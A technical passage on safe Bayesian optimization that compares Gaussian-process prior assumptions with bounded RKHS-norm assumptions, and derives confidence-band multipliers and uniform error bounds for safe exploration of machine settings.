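The kernel distance has a second meaning. Under the prior, F(x) − F(x′) has variance k(x, x) + k(x′, x′) − 2k(x, x′), so d(x, x′) is its standard deviation. Kanagawa and colleagues prove that this match holds for every linear quantity A(f) that is bounded on the RKHS, such as a value, a difference, an average over an interval or, for a smooth kernel, a slope:

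√E[A(F)²] = the largest |A(f)| among functions with ‖f‖ ≤ 1

Let A(f) be a weighted sum of values of f. The root-mean-square of A(F) over draws F from the zero-mean prior with kernel k equals the maximum of A(f) over RKHS functions f of norm at most 1, which involves no probability. To prove this, write A(f) as the inner product of f with a fixed RKHS function g, which is a weighted sum of slices k(·, x). Among functions of norm 1, the inner product is largest for g/‖g‖, where it equals ‖g‖. Replacing each slice k(·, x) in g with the random number F(x) gives A(F), a Gaussian random number with standard deviation ‖g‖.

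If a function's RKHS norm is at most B, every linear quantity computed from it lies within B prior standard deviations of zero. Under the prior, a given quantity falls outside that range with probability 4.6% for B = 2, 0.27% for B = 3 and 0.006% for B = 4.

These percentages apply to one quantity at a time, whereas the norm bound covers all of them at once. The coefficients aₙ of f in the basis eₙ are linear quantities with prior standard deviation 1. If f is in the ball with B = 2, all its coefficients lie between −2 and 2. About one in 22 of a prior draw's coefficients falls outside that range, so the draw is not in the ball.

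### A safety cliff

Suppose h = 0, f(0) = 1 and f(0.5) = −1, so that a comfortably safe setting and an unsafe one are half a length scale apart. The smallest norm of any function with these two values is √(yᵀK⁻¹y) = √(2/(1 − 0.882)) = 4.13. Under the prior, F(0) − F(0.5) has standard deviation 0.485, so a drop of 2 is 4.13 standard deviations, the same number as the norm. A draw from the prior falls by at least 2 between these points with probability about 1 in 54,000.

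A function in the ball with B = 2 can drop by at most 0.97 between x = 0 and x = 0.5, so if f(0) = 1, then f(0.5) is at least 0.03 and the setting is safe. Under the prior, after an exact reading of 1 at x = 0, the value at 0.5 has mean 0.88 and standard deviation 0.47, so there is a 3% chance that it is below 0. An engineer who trusts B = 2 can move straight to 0.5, but one who trusts only the prior would want to test a point in between first.

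The choice of kernel matters as much as the choice between the two assumptions. With a length scale of 0.25 instead of 1, a norm of only 1.52 is enough for the same cliff, and the cliff's prior probability is 6.4%. The next table shows the effect of smoothness for a length scale of 1.

| Kernel | Smallest norm, drop of 2 over 0.5 | Over 0.1 | Over 0.01 | Prior probability, drop of 2 or more over 0.5 |
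|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared-exponential | 4.1 | 20 | 200 | 0.00002 |
| Matérn, α = 3/2 | 3.0 | 12 | 116 | 0.001 |
| Matérn, α = 1/2 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 14 | 0.012 |

### The norm as a total budget

The height and slope bounds constrain f near one or two inputs. The norm also limits the combined size and variation of f across the whole domain, and the two assumptions differ most on this overall limit.

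Under the running kernel, neighbouring inputs 6 apart have a kernel value of about 10⁻⁸, so the matrix K is practically the identity. The smallest squared norm of a function with values y at such inputs is yᵀK⁻¹y, which is then practically the sum of the squared values. A function with values of ±1 at n of these inputs therefore has a squared norm of at least about n, and a sum of n separate bumps achieves this. The bound B = 3 limits the squared norm to 9, which allows nine bumps of height 1 or 36 bumps of height 0.5. This limit is the same whether the domain has length 60 or 60,000.

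On a domain from 0 to 1,000 there are 167 such places. For any function in the ball with B = 3, the root-mean-square value over them is at most 0.23. Under the prior, the 167 values are practically independent, each with standard deviation 1, so about 53 of them lie beyond ±1. There is also a 36% chance that at least one lies beyond ±3, a limit that no function in the ball can exceed.

A bound on the RKHS norm can make the function's value at one point restrict its values far away. In the extreme case where B = 2 and f(0) = 2, f(0) is as large as the bound allows, so f must be exactly 2·k(·, 0). That single reading fixes the function everywhere, including f(3) = 0.02. Under the prior, the same reading leaves f(3) with a standard deviation very close to 1. It is hard to think of a physical reason why a high score at one setting should limit the score at a distant one.

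The engineer has to raise B to allow for ordinary variation over a large domain. For a draw from the prior, the sum of squares over the 167 places is usually between 130 and 204, which a ball of radius 15 would accommodate. But that ball also contains a bump of height 15 at a single place, to which the prior gives a probability below 10⁻⁴⁹. The slope limit also rises to 15, so the rule based on kernel distance certifies inputs only up to 0.07 away from an exact reading of 1, instead of 0.52.

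In the drone experiment, each gain ranged over 14 length scales. A grid over two gains with three length scales between neighbours has 25 points, so a score that departs from its mean by one prior standard deviation at each point has a norm of roughly 5. Each additional gain with the same range multiplies the number of points by five. Tokmak and colleagues therefore work with smaller sub-domains, each with its own norm. The norm of f on a sub-domain is the smallest norm of any RKHS function that agrees with f there, so it cannot exceed the norm on the whole domain. If f has nine such bumps, a sub-domain that contains only one needs a B of about 1 instead of 3.

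### What membership excludes

Some functions have no finite norm at all. Under the running kernel, every RKHS function has the form

f(x) = exp(−x²/2) · Σₙ aₙ xⁿ/√(n!)

with coefficients no larger than ‖f‖. Since √(n!) grows faster than any fixed number to the power n, the series converges for every x, which makes f analytic: a convergent power series describes it everywhere. Two analytic functions that agree on an interval, however short, agree everywhere. This rules out several things that machines do:

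- Contact: a force that is exactly zero until a gripper touches an object, and positive afterwards.
- Saturation: a response that stops changing once a motor reaches its limit.
- Switching: a controller that follows one formula on one side of a setting and another formula on the other side.

A non-zero constant is analytic but lies outside this RKHS. For f = 1, the series must equal exp(x²/2), which requires a₂ₘ² = (2m)!/(4ᵐ(m!)²). These squares shrink like 1/√(πm), so their sum diverges. On a short interval this exclusion matters little in practice, because the first four non-zero terms give a function of norm 1.48 that stays within 0.002 of 1 on [−1, 1]. Staying close to 1 on a long interval takes a larger norm. The average of f over [0, 100] has a prior standard deviation of 0.158, so a function with an average of 1 there needs a norm of at least 6.3.

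The prior rules out most of the same functions. The coefficients of a draw grow so slowly that its series also converges everywhere, so draws under the running kernel are analytic with probability one. The Bayesian reading therefore excludes contact, saturation and switching, as the frequentist one does. The constant function fits neither assumption well. Karvonen informally describes draws as functions whose squared coefficients stay away from both zero and infinity, but the constant function's squared coefficients shrink towards zero.

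Matérn kernels exclude fewer functions. Kanagawa and colleagues explain that the squared RKHS norm of a Matérn kernel equals, up to constant factors, the sum of the integrals of f² and of each squared derivative of f up to order α + d/2. A function in the RKHS can therefore have a jump in a derivative of high enough order. If the jth derivative jumps, the Fourier transform falls off like 1/ωʲ⁺¹, and the function has every Sobolev order below j + 1/2 but not j + 1/2 itself. The table lists the sharpest jump that RKHS functions can have. With two inputs, the jump occurs along a line.

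| Kernel | One input | Two inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Matérn, α = 1/2 | slope | second derivative |
| Matérn, α = 3/2 | second derivative | third derivative |
| Matérn, α = 5/2 | third derivative | fourth derivative |
| Squared-exponential | none | none |

For every kernel in the table, the RKHS excludes functions that jump in value. A function whose slope changes abruptly, as at a stiff contact, is in the RKHS only for α = 1/2 with one input, so the objective of a two-gain problem with such a contact is in none of these spaces.

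### Is membership or the bound the stronger assumption?

Fiedler and colleagues call membership in the RKHS "a harmless assumption" in most cases, but a known upper bound on the norm "a severe limitation". Tokmak and colleagues agree, arguing that membership restricts little because, for many kernels, RKHS functions can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired.

When the algorithm works on a finite set of inputs, as SafeOpt does, the exclusions of contact and saturation no longer count against this view. For squared-exponential and Matérn kernels, K is invertible for any finite set of distinct inputs, so any list of values on the set can be matched by some RKHS function. The drone team's 10,000 gain pairs could therefore have any scores without violating membership. All the protection comes from B rather than from membership, because for any value at a new input, some RKHS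 function takes that value and also fits the measurements so far.

The excluded shapes then have large norms. A jump of 2 between neighbouring grid points 0.01 apart requires a norm of at least 200 under the running kernel. On a continuous domain, RKHS functions that closely approximate these shapes also have large norms. Take a contact function that is 0 for x < 0 and 2x for x ≥ 0, and let g be an RKHS function within ε of it. Then g(−δ) − 2g(0) + g(δ) is at least 2δ − 4ε for any step δ. The prior standard deviation of this combination is at most √3·δ², so the norm of g is at least (2δ − 4ε)/(√3·δ²). With δ = 4ε, this bound is 0.144/ε, so the norm must be at least 14 for ε = 0.01 and at least 144 for ε = 0.001. The membership assumption is therefore harmless in the literal sense, but an engineer who accepts it for a machine with contacts must also accept a much larger B.

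Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) argue in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that nobody can currently derive a numerical value for B from realistic knowledge of the machine in non-trivial cases. An engineer can't tune B by trial either, because the safety requirement applies from the first test. Choosing a very large B for caution can leave the algorithm unable to certify any new input as safe, and it is not even clear which values count as very large.

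For the running kernel, a norm bound implies a slope limit, but a slope limit implies almost nothing about the norm. For example, the function f(x) = exp(−x²/2)·sin(ωx)/ω has height below 1/ω and slope never above 1. The power series of the sine gives its squared norm, ‖f‖² = sinh(ω²)/ω², which grows without limit as ω increases.

| ω | Height below | Slope at most | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.1 |
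| 2 | 0.50 | 1 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1 | 21 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1 | 527 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 1 | 37,900 |

An engineer who knew only that f stays within ±0.2 and never changes faster than 1 per unit could not tell whether the norm bound B should be 1 or 40,000. Measurements, even exact ones, can show that a proposed B is too small but cannot confirm that it is large enough.

The claim is weaker for rougher kernels. For the Matérn kernel with α = 3/2, length scale 1 and a single input on [0, T], the norm has an explicit form:

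‖f‖² = f(0)² + f′(0)²/3 + (1/20.8) ∫ (f″ + 3.46 f′ + 3f)² dx

If the height, slope and second derivative of f are all at most 1, and T = 10, then the norm is at most 5.3. An engineer who can defend those three limits can therefore use B = 5.3. For this kernel, however, that bound guarantees only that the slope is at most 9.2, although the engineer started with a slope limit of 1. This supports Fiedler and colleagues' proposal to base safety directly on the slope limit and a limit on the noise.

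Tokmak and colleagues instead estimate B during the experiment. They generate random RKHS functions that fit the measurements so far, and take B from the upper end of those functions' norms. Their guarantee requires the norms of f and the random functions to be independent samples from the same distribution. This is an assumption about a population of functions, the kind the frequentist reading was supposed to avoid.

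### What the prior commits one to

The Bayesian reading assumes a full probability distribution over f instead of a norm bound B, and in several respects the distribution specifies more about f than the bound does.

Prior draws have a typical roughness as well as a maximum one. The RKHS of a Matérn kernel contains functions much smoother than the kernel, and the norm ball contains the zero function. A draw with α = 3/2 always has the same limited smoothness, and it is equally rough across the whole domain. A function that is smooth except for one kink may have the same Sobolev order, but no draw looks like it. Draws also have a typical height. The sum of squares over the 167 places falls below 100 with probability less than one in a thousand, so a function that stays within ±0.5 throughout is not a plausible draw. Expecting a taller function than the true one is often harmless, because a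 flatter function tends to stay inside a band built for taller ones, but expecting a flatter function than the true one is dangerous.

The prior also determines how the values of f in different regions vary together. Suppose a worn battery lowers the score by 1 at every setting in a domain 100 length scales long. Under the running kernel, different regions vary almost independently, so an average shift of that size is 6.3 standard deviations from the mean and has a probability of about one in ten billion. The ball with B = 3 also excludes a shift this large. Adding a constant c² to the kernel fixes the problem under both readings. The prior then includes a random offset with standard deviation c, and the RKHS gains the constant functions, with norm 1/c for the function 1.

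Gaussian tails are harder to correct. Suppose one machine in a thousand has a fault that makes f drop by 2 between x = 0 and x = 0.5. The prior gives this drop a probability of 0.00002, which is about 50 times too low. Raising the prior standard deviation from 1 to 1.33 brings the probability to one in a thousand, but it also widens the error bars for every machine without the fault. If the fault causes a drop of 3 instead, the corrected prior still gives it a probability of only two in a million. A Gaussian distribution cannot describe a population in which most machines are well behaved and a few are very different, whatever its variance.

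## The confidence band when the function is a draw from the prior

If an engineer accepts the prior, including its variance, length scale and Gaussian tails, the confidence band takes a few lines to derive. The derivation does not use a norm, because the prior determines the exact distribution of f(x) after any set of measurements.

### The multiplier

For a fixed input x and time t, f(x) is Gaussian given the first t − 1 readings, with mean μₜ₋₁(x) and standard deviation σₜ₋₁(x). The standardised error r = (f(x) − μₜ₋₁(x))/σₜ₋₁(x) is therefore standard normal and falls outside ±1.96 with probability 5%, so 1.96 is the right multiplier for a 95% band at one input and one time. The frequentist setting had no such statement for a single input and time until *On Improved Regret Bounds In Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Noise* (2024) proved one for independent Gaussian noise.

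To cover many inputs, Srinivas and colleagues replace the exact Gaussian tail with a simpler upper bound. For any c > 0,

P(|r| > c) ≤ exp(−c²/2)

The union bound then states that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities, however the events are related. With |D| inputs, the probability that any of them leaves the band at time t is at most |D|·exp(−βₜ²/2). To cover all times, they allot the failure probability 6δ/(π²t²) to time t. These portions add up to δ, because the sum of 1/t² over all t is π²/6. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for the multiplier gives

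βₜ = √(2 ln(|D| t² π² / (6δ)))

With 1,000 inputs, t = 100 and δ = 0.05, the fraction inside the logarithm is 3.3 × 10⁸ and the multiplier is 6.26. The table shows where the increase from 1.96 comes from.

| What the band has to cover, with δ = 0.05 | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| One input, one time, exact Gaussian tail | 1.96 |
| One input, one time, simpler tail bound | 2.45 |
| 1,000 inputs, one time | 4.45 |
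| 1,000 inputs, all times: value at t = 10 | 5.48 |
| 1,000 inputs, all times: value at t = 100 | 6.26 |
| 1,000 inputs, all times: value at t = 1,000 | 6.96 |

The multiplier grows slowly because |D| and t appear inside a logarithm. A million inputs instead of 1,000 would raise it only from 6.26 to 7.28. Even so, a larger multiplier certifies fewer settings. In the one-gain example, with h = 0 and a single reading of 1 at x = 0, the multiplier 2 certified gains between −0.46 and 0.46. With 1,000 candidate gains, the formula gives 4.86 for the second test, and the certified interval shrinks to ±0.18. For the drone's 10,000 pairs of gains, the formula would have given 6.2 by the thirtieth flight, whereas the team used 2.

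Part of this extra width comes from the union bound, which ignores the tendency of neighbouring inputs to fail together. For 1,000 unrelated inputs at one time, the exact multiplier is 4.05, close to the bound's 4.45. But under the running kernel, 1,000 gains packed into an interval of length 2 move almost together. Before any test, a multiplier of about 2.4 would cover them all, which can be checked with Rice's formula for how often a smooth random function crosses a level.

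Srinivas and colleagues derived the band as a step towards their Theorem 1, which concerns regret: the total shortfall, over T tests, between the best possible value of f and the values at the tested inputs. Their algorithm always tests the input with the highest upper edge. If the band holds, the best value of f is at most that upper edge, so test t falls short by at most 2βₜ·σₜ₋₁(xₜ). Summing over tests gives, with probability at least 1 − δ over draws and noise,

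regret after T tests ≤ √(C·T·β_T²·γ_T) for all T, where C = 8/ln(1 + 1/s²)

Here γ_T is the information gain, the most information that T noisy measurements can provide about f under the model. It limits how long σ can stay large at the tested inputs, but it does not enter the multiplier as it does in the frequentist band. In their experiments, Srinivas and colleagues scaled βₜ² down by a factor of 5, which would reduce the multiplier from 6.26 to 2.80, and the theorem would no longer cover the band.

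### Why choosing inputs from the data costs nothing extra

A safe-exploration rule chooses inputs where the lower edge of the confidence band is high. If the function is fixed, the rule can therefore favour inputs where noise has pushed the estimate too high. The posterior mean already accounts for this effect when the function is a draw from the correct prior.

Suppose a machine has 100 unrelated settings, each with prior standard deviation 1, and an engineer tests each once with noise of standard deviation 1. The highest of the 100 readings averages 3.55. The posterior mean at that setting is half the reading, so it averages 1.77, and so does the true value there. If the function were instead fixed at 0 everywhere, the highest reading would average 2.51 and the posterior mean there 1.25.

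The proof needs only the fact that the inputs x₁, …, xₜ₋₁ are no longer random once we condition on the readings y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, because the rule computed each input from earlier readings. The posterior is therefore the same as if the engineer had fixed the inputs in advance. This fails if the choice of inputs depends on information the model lacks, for example if an operator avoids a setting because a colleague once saw it cause a crash.

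The next input xₜ is also fixed once the readings are, so f(xₜ) is exactly Gaussian with mean μₜ₋₁(xₜ) and standard deviation σₜ₋₁(xₜ). Srinivas and colleagues use this to prove a separate bound for the inputs the algorithm actually tests, in which |D| disappears:

βₜ = √(2 ln(t² π² / (6δ)))

At t = 100 and δ = 0.05, this multiplier is 5.04. An engineer who only wants to avoid unsafe tests can use this smaller multiplier, whether there are 1,000 candidate inputs or infinitely many. The larger one is necessary for claims about untested inputs, such as the claim that the whole certified region is safe to use.

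### From a grid to a continuum

If x can be any point of an interval, |D| is infinite and the union bound gives no finite band. The remedy is to apply it on a fine grid and bound how much f can change between grid points, which requires a limit on how steep draws can be.

Srinivas and colleagues assume that for some constants a and b, each partial derivative of a draw exceeds L somewhere with probability at most a·exp(−L²/b²). For d inputs, each between 0 and r, their multiplier is then

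βₜ = √(2 ln(2t²π²/(3δ)) + 2d ln(t² d b r √(ln(4da/δ))))

For the running kernel on an interval of length 2, a = 2.1 and b = √2 satisfy the assumption, and the multiplier at t = 100 is 7.1. The assumption holds for squared-exponential kernels and for Matérn kernels with α > 2. It fails for the Matérn kernel with α = 1/2, whose draws have no slope almost anywhere, and Srinivas and colleagues conjecture that no result of this form holds for that kernel. Their regret proof needs the band only at the tested inputs and near the best input, so it does not establish a band over the whole continuous domain.

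Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2019), in *Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control*, prove such a band for a given data set. They lay a grid over the domain so that every point is within a distance τ of a grid point. Let M(τ) be the number of grid points. On the grid, the union bound gives the multiplier β = √(2 ln(M(τ)/δ)). Between grid points, f changes by at most L_f·τ and the posterior mean by at most L_μ·τ, where L_f and L_μ are their slope limits, and the posterior standard deviation changes by at most an amount ω(τ). So with probability at least 1 − δ, for every x in the domain,

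|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ β·σ(x) + (L_f + L_μ)·τ + β·ω(τ)

The theorem assumes that f is a draw from the prior, that the noise is independent and Gaussian with the variance used in the model, that the domain is closed and bounded, and that the kernel and f both have bounded slopes. L_μ and ω(τ) follow from the kernel and the data, but L_f has to come from elsewhere, sometimes from a simplified physical model.

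If no bound on the function's slope is known, Lederer and colleagues derive one from the prior. The slope of a draw is a draw from another Gaussian process, whose kernel is a second derivative of k. They bound the expected maximum of that process, then use the Borell–TIS inequality to bound the chance that the maximum lies far above its expectation. This requires a kernel with continuous derivatives up to the fourth order, which excludes the Matérn kernel with α = 3/2. The slope bound can fail with probability up to δ_L, which raises the total failure probability from δ to at most δ + δ_L.

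The formula's slope limits are very cautious. For the running kernel on an interval of length 2 with δ_L = 0.025, it gives L_f = 52, although the probability that a draw's slope exceeds 2.8 somewhere on the interval is only about 2.5%. A later version in Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2021), *Uniform Error and Posterior Variance Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, reduces 52 to about 33. The excess hardly matters, because L_f is multiplied by τ, which a finer grid makes smaller while raising the band's multiplier only logarithmically. The next table applies the 2019 theorem to the two readings of the one-gain example (1 at x = 0 and 0.9 at x = 0.4), on the interval [−1, 1] with δ = δ_L = 0.025.

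| Grid distance τ | Multiplier β | Constant added to the band |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 5.2 | 0.29 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 6.0 | 0.033 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 6.8 | 0.004 |

The grid exists only in the proof, so the band requires no computation at the grid points. In a simulated control task with 81 training points, Lederer and colleagues used τ = 10⁻⁸ and found that their L_f was 10 to 100 times too large, with little effect on the band. The simulated system followed a fixed formula and was not a draw from the prior, so the test supports the claim that the band is easy to compute but not its 99% confidence level.

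*Safe Event-triggered Gaussian Process Learning for Barrier-Constrained Control* (2024) absorbs the added constant into the multiplier. The engineer picks the smallest posterior standard deviation the band should resolve, and a smaller choice makes the multiplier larger.

### What the 95% covers

An engineer runs the same exploration procedure, with δ = 0.05, on each machine in a fleet of 1,000 whose safety functions are independent draws from the prior. On average, at most 50 of the functions will leave their bands at some input and time. The number could exceed 50 in a particular fleet, but it will usually be far lower because the union bound is loose.

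The guarantee doesn't limit how often the band fails for any one machine. The simplest band, for example, uses one reading at x = 0 with noise of standard deviation 0.1, the running kernel, and the multiplier 1.96 at the single input x = 0.5. Across the fleet, it fails for exactly 5% of machines on average. The draw accounts for 97% of the variance of the estimate's error at x = 0.5, and the noise accounts for the rest, so whether the band fails depends mostly on which machine the engineer owns. A machine with f(0) = 1 and f(0.5) = 0.88 practically never violates the band, while one with f(0) = 1 and f(0.5) = −0.4 violates it in more than 99.9% of runs repeated with fresh noise.

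A frequentist guarantee, by contrast, would limit failures to 5% of repeated runs on each machine in the norm ball.

A defender of the Bayesian reading can narrow the population somewhat. The derivation conditions on the readings, so at each time the bound also holds among the machines that would have returned the same readings as this one. But the failures within that group are still concentrated in particular machines, and the engineer doesn't know whether this is one of them.

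Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, argue that this is the wrong kind of guarantee for robust control. A robust method first builds a set of models that contains the true system with high probability, then designs a controller that works for every model in the set. They require a frequentist guarantee for the first step. The survey *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025) likewise recommends non-Bayesian bounds for applications that need robust safety guarantees with a stated probability.

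Lederer and colleagues defend the prior on different grounds. They call their assumption weaker than a norm bound because the functions a Gaussian process can produce form a much larger space than the RKHS. For squared-exponential kernels, they identify that space with all continuous functions. But the 95% probability is an average over draws from the prior, so the band need not hold for every function in the space. Draws under a squared-exponential kernel are analytic with probability one, so the band could fail for every continuous function that isn't analytic without changing that probability.

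### Where the band depends on the prior being right

The multiplier is correct only if the fleet follows the prior that produced μ and σ. If the machines have a length scale of 0.5 while the model uses 1, then in the example with one reading at x = 0, the band with multiplier 1.96 fails at x = 0.5 for 27% of machines instead of 5%. The multiplier can also be wrong if the noise has heavier tails than the model assumes, because f(x) is then no longer Gaussian given the data. The survey on predictive control mentions a variant based on Student-t processes, which is looser but more robust to outliers.

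Engineers rarely know the length scale, so they usually fit it by choosing the value that makes the readings most probable. In *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications*, Capone, Lederer and Hirche (2022) explain that this is dangerous with few readings, because short and long length scales may fit the data about equally well and the fit can settle on one that is too long. The posterior standard deviation then grows too slowly away from the data, where exploration relies on it.

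Their remedy extends the Bayesian reading by one level. They treat the length scale as random too, with a prior of its own, and use the data to find a range ϑ′ ≤ ϑ ≤ ϑ″ that contains it with probability 1 − δ. For a broad class of kernels, including squared-exponential and Matérn, they show that the standard deviation at any length scale in the range is at most √(ϑ″/ϑ′) times the one at the shortest, ϑ′ (with several inputs, the ratios multiply). So they compute σ with ϑ′ and enlarge the multiplier to

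√(ϑ″/ϑ′) · (β + 2‖y‖/s)

where β is the largest multiplier required by any length scale in the range, and ‖y‖ is the square root of the sum of squared readings. The extra term allows for the change in the posterior mean when the length scale changes. The result holds with probability (1 − δ)(1 − ρ), where ρ is the failure probability for a known length scale.

For the two readings 1 and 0.9 with s = 0.1, the extra term adds 27 to the multiplier before the length-scale factor. Capone and colleagues concede that the theoretical value is too high to use, and they set the squared multiplier to 2 for all methods in their experiments. The table gives the share of test points outside the band. The ordinary method uses fitted length scales, and the fully Bayesian method averages over possible length scales.

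| Data set and number of training points | Ordinary | Fully Bayesian | Capone and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices, 50 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| Boston house prices, 450 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| Wine quality, 200 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Sarcos robot arm, 850 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.08 |
| Sarcos robot arm, 10,000 | 0.97 | not run | 0.01 |

A squared multiplier of 2 means a multiplier of 1.41, and if the Gaussian model were correct, errors would exceed 1.41 standard deviations about 16% of the time. The share on the robot arm was 0.98, so the fitted model was badly overconfident, and twelve times as much data did not correct this. The shorter length scale helped in every row. The Boston result of 0.35 is still about twice the share expected from a correct model, so using a range of length scales doesn't fix every fault in a prior. No method used the theoretical multiplier, so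 the experiment gives no evidence about how often the guaranteed band fails.

Capone and colleagues' method has no direct counterpart for a fixed function with a bounded norm, which they also count as a strong argument for the Bayesian reading. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe acknowledge this gap in the bounded-norm approach and leave fitted hyperparameters as an open question. The Bayesian reading does have a practical advantage here, but the advantage depends on a further assumption about a population, this time of length scales.

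### When a population is what the engineer knows

Sometimes the prior can be estimated using earlier functions from the same source. Srinivas and colleagues tested their algorithm on temperature readings that 46 sensors took every minute for five days. They computed the covariance between sensors from the first two-thirds of the data, used it as the kernel, and drew the functions to be optimised from the remaining third. They did the same with a month of morning traffic speeds from 357 road sensors. Similarly, a manufacturer who has measured 500 units of a motor can use them to estimate how units vary when modelling unit 501, but has no obvious way to turn that evidence into an upper bound on the norm that holds for every future unit.

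Engineers with less data may still know roughly how high and how steep such functions get. Lederer and colleagues (2021) turn this knowledge into constraints on fitting. If an engineer believes that the slope exceeds some value with at least a given probability, the fitted prior's slope bound must be at least that value. This condition is only necessary, and it is weak because the slope bound is cautious. On an interval of length 2, the running kernel would meet the constraint set by a belief that slopes reach 30 with probability 2.5%, although its draws exceed a slope of 3 in only about 1.5% of cases.

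With a population of units, the manufacturer can also run a check that a norm bound doesn't allow, which is to compute bands for units whose functions are already well measured and count how often the functions leave them. With several hundred units, this would reveal a 1.96 band that fails 27% of the time instead of 5%. It could not confirm the multiplier of 6.26, which requires that at t = 100 the function leaves the band at each input with probability at most three in a billion. For probabilities that small, the manufacturer has to trust that the tails are Gaussian.

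## The confidence band when the function is fixed and its norm is bounded

An engineer with one machine and no population to compare it with may still trust an upper bound B on the norm of f. If the measurements are exact, that bound alone gives a band that is certain to contain f, but with noise the guarantee is only probabilistic.

### Exact measurements

Set s = 0 in the formulas for μ and σ. The estimate is a weighted sum of the readings, μ(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ(x)·yᵢ, with weights w(x) = K⁻¹κ(x). Each exact reading yᵢ = f(xᵢ) is the inner product of f with a kernel slice, so

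f(x) − μ(x) = ⟨f, k(·, x) − Σᵢ wᵢ(x) k(·, xᵢ)⟩

The norm of the function on the right is σ(x), which is why σ(x) is the worst error over functions of norm at most 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ B·σ(x)

This holds at every input and after every measurement, whatever rule picked the inputs. The derivation needs no union bound, grid or δ.

The readings themselves allow a narrower band. The estimate μ is the function of smallest norm that passes through the data, and its squared norm is yᵀK⁻¹y. The difference f − μ is zero at every tested input, so it is orthogonal to μ, and Pythagoras gives ‖f‖² = ‖μ‖² + ‖f − μ‖². What remains of the budget B² for the difference is B² − yᵀK⁻¹y, and the band becomes

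|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ σ(x)·√(B² − yᵀK⁻¹y)

No narrower band is valid for every function in the ball, because for each x some function of norm B passes through all the data and reaches the band's edge at x.

With the running kernel, B = 2, h = 0 and an exact reading of 1 at x = 0, the band Bσ certifies gains up to 0.47 away, and the sharper band certifies gains up to 0.54 away. The estimate at x = 0.4 is then 0.92. If a second exact reading there is 0.9, it uses almost none of the remaining budget of 3, and the sharper band's multiplier stays at 1.73. A reading of 0.5 uses 1.2 of that budget and lowers the multiplier to 1.34. A reading of 0.27 lowers it to 0.34, and below 0.26 no function in the ball fits the data. The sharper band is therefore narrowest just before the data rule out B, so an engineer who has set B too low may see a very narrow band shortly before that happens.

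### Bias and noise

With noise, the weights are w(x) = (K + s²I)⁻¹κ(x). Call s² the regularisation. On the Bayesian reading it is the noise variance, but here the engineer may choose it freely, because the real noise is sub-Gaussian with its own scale R (for Gaussian noise, the standard deviation). The error splits into two parts:

f(x) − μ(x) = [f(x) − Σᵢ wᵢ(x) f(xᵢ)] − Σᵢ wᵢ(x) εᵢ

The bracket is the bias, the error that the estimate would make with these weights if the readings were exact. It is again an inner product of f with a known function. Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues (2026), in *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise*, expand the norm of that function and obtain

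|bias| ≤ B·b(x), where b(x)² = σ²(x) − s²‖w(x)‖²

So the posterior variance σ² is the sum of b², which comes from the bias, and s²‖w‖², the variance of the noise part if the noise has standard deviation s. For one reading at x = 0 with s = 0.1, b(0.5) is 0.470 and s‖w(0.5)‖ is 0.087. If the function's norm is at most 2, bias can put the estimate off by 0.94 at x = 0.5, while noise typically contributes less than a tenth of that. At x = 0 the noise is larger, with a standard deviation of 0.099 compared with a bias of at most 0.02.

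If the engineer fixes all inputs in advance and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation s, the noise part at one x is Gaussian with standard deviation at most σ(x). A multiplier of B + 1.96 then gives a 95% band at one input and one time, but safe exploration does not fix its inputs in advance.

### Inputs chosen in the light of earlier noise

Suppose f is 0 at some setting and the noise has standard deviation 1. The engineer tests the setting once and moves on if the reading is positive, but tests it a second time if the reading is negative. Every reading has mean zero, but the average reading at that setting has mean 0.20, because a positive first reading keeps its full weight while a negative one gets weight one half. The weights depend on the noise they multiply, so the Gaussian calculation no longer applies, and a fixed f has no prior to correct for this.

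A crude remedy is a union bound over every sequence of inputs the rule could have picked. With 1,000 candidate gains and 100 tests, there are 1000¹⁰⁰ sequences, and the multiplier for the noise part would be about 37. The multiplier would also grow as the square root of the number of tests, so further data would hardly narrow the band.

A martingale argument does much better. With the regularisation set to R², the version sketched in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits* (Chowdhury and Gopalan, 2017) has four steps.

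1. Take any fixed function g and compute, after each test, M(g) = exp(Σᵢ [g(xᵢ)εᵢ/R² − g(xᵢ)²/(2R²)]). Each test multiplies M(g) by a new factor. Once the earlier noise has determined the next input, the sub-Gaussian condition ensures that this factor has mean at most 1. M(g) is like the fortune of a gambler who starts with 1 and plays a game that is fair or worse, with stakes that may depend on everything that has happened so far.
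2. Average M(g) over many functions g. The average is still such a fortune. Chowdhury and Gopalan draw g from the Gaussian process with kernel k, because the average then has a closed form: M = det(I + K/R²)^(−1/2) · exp(εᵀK(K + R²I)⁻¹ε/(2R²)).
3. A gambler in such a game ever reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, at all times together, εᵀK(K + R²I)⁻¹ε ≤ R²·(ln det(I + K/R²) + 2 ln(1/δ)).
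4. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the noise part at x is at most σ(x)/R times the square root of the left-hand side, for every x at once.

Adding the bias, which is at most Bσ(x), gives the multiplier

B + √(ln det(I + K/R²) + 2 ln(1/δ))

Half of the log-determinant is the information that readings at these inputs would give about f. This is at most the information gain γ, so B + √(2(γ + ln(1/δ))) is also a valid multiplier.

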